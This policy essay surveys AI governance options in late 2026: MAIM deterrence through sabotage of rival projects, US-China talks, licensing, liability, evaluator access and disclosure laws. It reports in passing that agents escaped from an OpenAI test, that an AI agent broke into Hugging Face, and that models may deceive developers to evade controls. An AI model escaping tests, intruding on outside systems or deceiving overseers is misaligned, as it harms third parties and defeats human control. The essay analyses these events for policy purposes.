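In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that governments would keep a promise to halt AI development. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that armies want the same abilities, such as hacking, that are meant to trigger a halt, and that each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

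Hendrycks and colleagues think fear could restrain countries where a promise can't. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. They describe a similar standoff over AI, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which countries would sabotage a rival's project if it made a bid to dominate them with superintelligence. They would have good reason to act because they would be in danger whether the rival lost control of its AI or succeeded.

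The sabotage could escalate in stages. Spies would first read a developer's messages. Agents or hackers could then quietly spoil a training run, which often goes wrong anyway, or openly attack the cooling and power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. They argue that burying a data centre for protection would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and still leave it open to hackers and insiders.

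Under this proposal, governments would make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions, to keep sabotage from turning into war. They would build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Inspections would help countries distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules.

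Threatening sabotage is more realistic than a treaty in one respect, because it doesn't require any other country's agreement. But a bid for AI dominance is harder to recognize than a missile launch, since it might look just like a company training its next product. A country could act too late if it waited for proof, or attack a harmless project if it acted on suspicion. Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because a government that blames a bug for its failed training run won't learn what its rival will tolerate.

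Sabotage may also cause less delay than it seems to. Around 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and was soon enriching more uranium than before. A developer with a backup of its weights could resume training from where it stopped, although replacing a destroyed data centre would take much longer. Destroying a data centre on the territory of a nuclear-armed state would risk the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

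Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to MIRI's position than their criticism of a halt suggests. The standoff they describe needs inspections to be stable, and MIRI's treaty needs members who are willing to disrupt a cheater's project.

### Détente between the United States and China

Ferguson, a historian, wants the two leading powers to start by treating AI as the superpowers came to treat nuclear weapons in the 1970s. They would use their shared dominance to stop models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos from spreading to anyone else. American companies would also have to agree to stop releasing ever stronger models to the public.

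The Soviet Union avoided serious talks about limiting its missiles until it had caught up. Ferguson thinks China, by contrast, needs talks now because it is behind in AI and has reason to fear an American cyber attack. He fears that without talks, Beijing might try to take control of Taiwan and its chip factories before the American lead grows.

This is a better explanation of why China might negotiate than of why the United States would. Ferguson argues that the United States has reason to negotiate because it is weaker than it thinks. It pays more in interest than it spends on defence, and it couldn't reopen the Strait of Hormuz by force. That is a reason to avoid expensive arms races in general, but an administration that believes AI will restore American power could decide to race instead.

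Time may also be running out to keep Mythos-level models confined to two countries. According to Ferguson, Anthropic estimated in the spring that open models and foreign programmes would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months. Nuclear negotiators had much longer. The NPT took effect 25 years after the first bomb, and only five countries had tested one by then.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

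In a September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown and asked for China's cooperation, but he also urged Washington to keep the best chips and chipmaking tools from China. Beijing took the essay as an attempt to hold China back. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China had a commercial motive to object, but the Soviet Union had raised much the same objection to the Baruch Plan.

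Trump attacked the idea of a slowdown, calling it part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any global mechanism for controlling AI, according to Newsit's *Οι επικεφαλής του AI ενημερώνουν τον ΟΗΕ* (2026).

The Security Council discussed AI the next day. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with common tests and ways to verify their results. Altman wanted shared standards and fast incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). France called for an international framework, and China for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the United States opposed a global regulator and wanted international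 work to focus on sharing best practices. Russia wanted each state to set its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Two of the five countries with a veto therefore opposed anything like an IAEA for AI.

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public. Like the American chip rules, these controls would restrict exports but not domestic development.

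Trump and Xi Jinping have nevertheless started to talk. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer considered a target or just approved whatever the machine suggested.

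A day later Trump, who had rejected global controls two months earlier, announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details. He also said that he wanted to sell China only older chips, but that China would make its own if it couldn't buy them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he is right, the threat of cutting off chips will weaken as Chinese factories improve, so any agreement that relies on it will be easier to enforce now than later.

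The most practical step so far is a channel for discussing AI safety, which the American and Chinese leaders agreed to in September. The White House said this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to in June 1963, while they were still arguing about test inspections. The hotline needed no inspectors and was working by the end of August. An AI version could be useful if an AI agent broke into a Chinese or American network and the victim, like Hugging Face in July, couldn't tell who had sent it.

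## Which laws and rules could change companies' incentives?

A government can license AI companies at home, make them buy insurance or put inspectors in their offices without China's consent. Such rules can't end a race between states, but they can make a company pay for more of the damage it might do. They can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious by holding a company's rivals to the same standard.

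### Licensing

An American AI company can now usually release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the company, which has to show in advance that the risk is below a set limit. This principle, known as "affirmative safety", is central to modern nuclear regulation, according to Hatz. Under licensing, no company can launch a model without testing it, so companies have much less to gain by hurrying.

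In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Its staff also use a benchmark that is easier to check, that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Across the roughly 95 American reactors, that would mean at most about one such accident a century. The benchmark guides the NRC's decisions but isn't a strict legal limit.

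Engineers estimate the risk by multiplying the chances of each step towards an accident. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, both backup generators fail in one of every 500 such outages, and in one of every ten of those cases nobody restores power in time. This sequence would damage the core about once in 100,000 years. The engineers add up every sequence they can think of and compare the total with the benchmark.

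Such estimates can be too optimistic. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out the backup power of several reactors, and a calculation that treats each failure as independent would underestimate the risk of such an event.

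AI has no equivalent of core damage that everyone agrees to count, and nobody has measured how often each safeguard fails. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised many tests of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI doing AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about model use that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

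The best objection to licensing AI is that no one has a figure for the probability of a serious accident, but more than 50 American power reactors were already running when the first full study of reactor accident probabilities came out in 1975. Regulators had licensed them using engineering rules, such as requirements for backup cooling and a strong containment building. An AI regulator could likewise start by requiring secure storage of model weights, isolated test environments and outside testing. It would have less knowledge to work from than the early nuclear regulators, who understood the physics of reactors.

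Lawmakers would also have to decide what needs a licence. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue against rules aimed at particular models. They say that compute thresholds soon go out of date, and that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They would instead regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, much as American law regulates banks and insurers.

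Another advantage of regulating companies is that the rules can cover what they do before releasing a model. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped in OpenAI's July test, and roughly 95% of them ran an internal research model that the public had never used.

### Liability and insurance

Liability deals with the damage that a company causes but doesn't pay for. American nuclear law has the most developed example. In the 1950s companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would jointly cover only $60 million. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which added $500 million of government cover and capped what the industry could owe. Reactor operators have since replaced the government's share with their own money, and the current arrangement has three layers:

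| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance bought in advance | The insurers of the plant that had the accident | $500 million per site |
| Payments after the accident | Every reactor operator in the country | Up to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion in all |
| Anything more | Nobody automatically, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation | No set amount |

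All operators contribute to the second layer, in yearly instalments of up to about $25 million per reactor. If a reactor in Ohio melts down, a company in Arizona has to help pay, which gives every operator a reason to care how the others run their plants. For the worst accidents, operators also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

Critics call the liability cap of nearly $16.5 billion a hidden subsidy because it wouldn't cover a severe accident. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of Fukushima at well over $100 billion. But removing the cap wouldn't give operators the money to cover the rest. Japanese law set no limit on the Fukushima operator's liability, yet the company couldn't pay and the government had to rescue it.

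Cristian Trout adapts the nuclear liability system to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Frontier developers would have to pay, up to a limit, for the most serious AI accidents whether or not they had been careless, and would have to buy insurance. Only the developer would be liable, so victims would know whom to sue. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor their customers and press for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have done.

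Insurers need some idea of how often accidents happen, though, and there is no record of AI catastrophes to work from. In a second paper that year, Trout proposes that the government insure the risks that private insurers won't, and charge each developer a fee based on a survey of experts. The fee would be partly guesswork, but it would give developers more reason to be careful than they have now, when an uninsured company pays nothing in advance for putting strangers at risk.

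Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would make AI companies pay before a catastrophe happens. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that when an AI system causes modest harm in a way that could have led to catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of case Weil has in mind. In the earlier example, a $1 trillion company's model leaves other people with $90 billion of expected damage. If the same carelessness is likely to cause 90 small accidents, courts could add $1 billion in punitive damages for each. The company would then face the full expected cost while it could still pay.

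American courts would struggle to do this under existing law. They usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has indicated that such awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Judges would also need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which a licensing authority doesn't know either. But the estimate wouldn't have to be exact, since even one that was too low would bring the company's costs closer to the full cost of the risk it creates.

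David Sacks thinks AI companies already have enough reason to be careful because they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyber attack (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). His argument is plausible for an attack that costs a few billion dollars, but it fails for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

### How nuclear companies police each other

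American reactor operators grade one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other companies spends about two weeks at a plant, watching people work and looking for bad habits. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

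At Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from INPO worked much better once a regulator had shown that it would shut a plant. INPO had warned the owner, Philadelphia Electric, about poor management for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a report for the company calling the case an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and the chairman and president soon left.

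Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, thinks AI companies could learn from the nuclear utilities because they are also "hostages of one another". AI companies share a reputation to some extent, as the reaction to Hugging Face showed, but they have no regulator like the NRC and no mutual insurer. They also have more secrets to protect. Utilities lost nothing by showing each other their control rooms because they served separate territories, while an engineer who spent two weeks inside a rival AI company would leave knowing how it trains its models.

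Competition doesn't necessarily prevent companies from regulating one another. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, kept working after independent companies bought almost half of America's reactors and began competing to sell power. Congress could also create the regulator that AI lacks and require AI companies to carry insurance. Protecting trade secrets is harder, and the obvious solution is to send inspectors who don't work for a competitor.

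### Who pays the evaluators, and what can they publish?

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would make it harder for companies to cut corners unnoticed. They would also give each company more reason to believe that its rivals were keeping their promises, which matters if they are all racing because they fear one another. At the White House later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord on outside evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

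Each company chooses its own evaluators and negotiates the terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes Anthropic's agreement of 15 October, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the four that OpenAI signed a month later. Three of the five show how much the terms vary:

| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish |
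|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with laptops, offices and employee-level access | Its own findings, without approval, apart from narrow redactions such as customer data and some details of model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports, but nothing learned from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
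| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks studying OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. METR will also study one large training run at OpenAI. Goodfire, the fourth evaluator, will mostly advise OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but concludes that it falls well short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. None of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety rules, which is an evaluator's main job.

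Even with better terms at Anthropic, METR has a great deal to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that big banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

Evaluators disagree about whether companies should pay them. METR refuses such payment, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair payment, as in more established industries. Anthropic will directly pay the consultancy Accenture, with which it already had a close business relationship. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude under that relationship (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore does not meet the standard proposed by a group of evaluators,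 who argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company with which they do other significant business (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

But it probably isn't getting the $1 billion fee that The American Conservative reported. According to Tom's Guide, each company expects to invest at least that much in AI safety over five years, which is different from one paying the other.

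Companies can pay for oversight without choosing who carries it out, as American national banks do. The banks pay fees to a federal agency, which appoints the examiners and decides what they look at, so a bank can't replace a strict examiner with a lenient one. A similar levy on frontier developers could fund evaluators chosen by a public body. Some of the studies in Hatz's review propose that private auditors check a company's management and security while public officials carry out the most important safety tests.

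### Is METR independent?

Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that METR is independent, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has confirmed some of those ties. It discloses in *Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky, a former unpaid adviser to METR, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president. He is no longer affiliated with METR.

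METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies. However, it uses a large amount of free access to their models, which is worth money and could be withdrawn by the companies. METR's *Why donate?* adds that it can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction.

The American Conservative's claim that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR is harder to check. METR's list of donors includes the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute, but not Open Philanthropy. But the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds that pass on other people's money. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a broader claim that METR ultimately depends on Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind Open Philanthropy, whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos did not verify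 this claim. If it were true, METR would have an indirect conflict of interest even though it takes nothing from Anthropic.

METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its list of donors. It published a review finding that Anthropic's risk report didn't support its own conclusion, which an evaluator that wanted to please the company would be unlikely to do. Karpf worries that badly paid evaluators will seek jobs at the companies they inspect, but this applies less to METR than to most evaluators. METR announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it has to compete directly with AI companies for staff.

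### Permission to slow down together

A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, so Amodei wants companies to be able to agree on limits. American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and a court could treat an agreement to develop AI more slowly as an agreement to restrict output. Holland & Knight finds that existing exemptions give only partial protection. One limits the damages companies risk when they do research together, but it wasn't written for agreements to do less research.

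Officials from both parties doubt that the companies need an exemption from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. In 2014 the government told companies that they could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Similar guidance could cover warnings about AI agents that escape from tests.

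That guidance wouldn't settle whether companies may agree on how fast to build. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the government also withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. European law raises the same difficulty, though Huijts suggests in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that careful talks about common safety standards may be lawful if they don't keep new competitors out.

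Sacks argues that Anthropic and OpenAI don't need anyone's permission to slow down, because each can do so on its own. No law stops them, and Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks without an exemption. But when two companies are closely matched, each may be willing to stop only if the other does. They therefore want to make a deal, which makes regulators suspicious because companies that want to fix prices have the same problem.

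Checking that rivals follow a shared rule can also help them avoid competing. The American Conservative describes how American railway companies once lobbied for a rule requiring them to publish their rates. The rule appeared to promote openness, and it also let members of a cartel see who was secretly offering discounts. Evaluators who confirm that every AI company is keeping to a speed limit could similarly protect the companies from competition while protecting the public.

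*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Developers pause voluntarily in the first version, by mutual agreement in the second, and on the verdict of a shared auditor in the third. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause. That version needs no antitrust exemption, because the companies aren't agreeing to anything among themselves. American law already lets competitors lobby together for such a rule, so they could ask Congress for it now.

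### Disclosure and whistleblowers

Disclosure laws leave decisions to companies but make bad ones harder to hide. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires covered developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

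The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of OpenAI's current revenue. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, and a voluntary code that several American companies signed in 2025 explains how to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual sales, which would be about $1.5 billion for OpenAI at its current revenue.

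Neither the Californian nor the European law clearly covers the July attack on Hugging Face. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and this attack caused neither. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but lawyers could argue about whether it applies. In Europe, internal research models and tests before release mostly fall outside the AI Act, according to Huijts. Legislators could close both gaps by requiring companies to report any unauthorised action against an outside system.

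Whistleblower protection also has a gap. SB 53 protects employees who take concerns about catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who take them to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed one researcher's account of the effect on staff, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, evaluators depend on employees, who are less likely to talk to them if they fear losing their jobs.

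Disclosure is still voluntary at the federal level. An executive order in early June 2026 set up a voluntary review of advanced models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in the same week OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and a Republican and a Democrat in Congress were circulating a draft "Great American AI Act". Less than two weeks later, the government used export controls to keep Anthropic's strongest models from foreigners, which suggests that it doesn't consider voluntary review sufficient when it is worried about a model.

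The companies would like one federal law instead of many state ones. The framework that Anthropic published with Amodei's June essay would require regular risk reports and outside evaluation, and would override state law only on the safety matters it covers. A draft bill that later leaked from Anthropic would override more. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it would displace so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. He also relays a critic's complaint that the bill would make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous system. A weak federal law that overrides state laws could therefore leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

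### Enforcement in late 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already pursue AI companies for unfair or deceptive business practices without a new AI law. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that it was seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios. If a company publishes a safety policy and ignores it, the FTC can argue that the company misled its customers. That makes voluntary promises more binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

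Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco on 12 November asking the court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, although the state's supreme court has accepted that an organisation can count resources it diverted to fight the practice. Judges may also hesitate to halt a whole industry under a general consumer law. If the plaintiffs did win, executives at other companies would be discouraged from voicing their fears publicly.

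Congress could write clearer rules. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Transformer judged after the election that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails that kept the United States close to China, but on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without his signature, and the law firm WilmerHale expects it to do both.

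### What nuclear regulation may have cost

Nuclear power is also the best argument against regulating AI heavily. For the same amount of electricity, air pollution from burning coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power does, even counting the deaths from Chernobyl. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. If safety rules made reactors too expensive to build, the rules may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

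Closing nuclear plants for safety reasons can increase harm from the power source that replaces them. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two nuclear plants because of safety problems. Severnini (2017) found that coal plants replaced almost all of the lost power, and that babies weighed less at birth in the places where pollution rose most.

It is harder to say how much regulation contributed to nuclear power's decline. American utilities were cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became more expensive. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT (2020) found that more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. But some of the extra supervision was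 a response to regulation, so the full effect of the rules is uncertain.

Regulators have a bias that could lead them to repeat the mistake with AI. The public blames them for accidents they allowed, but hardly anyone blames them for power stations or medicines they kept from being developed. Amodei, who wants AI to slow down, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In 2024, Congress tried to correct this bias by ordering the NRC to include in its mission a duty not to limit the benefits of nuclear technology unnecessarily. An AI regulator could have a similar duty from the start.

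Strict rules can also protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A licence that cost $100 million would equal 0.2% of OpenAI's yearly revenue but could bankrupt a start-up. This is one reason to apply the rules only to frontier developers, as Amodei suggests.

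How much delay is worth accepting depends on the danger. Suppose AI will soon save a million lives a year through better medicine, and a licensing rule delays this by six months, so that 500,000 more people die. A disaster that killed 360 million people, the direct toll of the largest nuclear war Xia considers, would be 720 times worse. The rule would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by more than about 0.14 percentage points. Delaying a model that can break into hardened networks by itself may reduce the chance by that much. Delaying software that reads X-rays would lead to deaths without preventing such a disaster.
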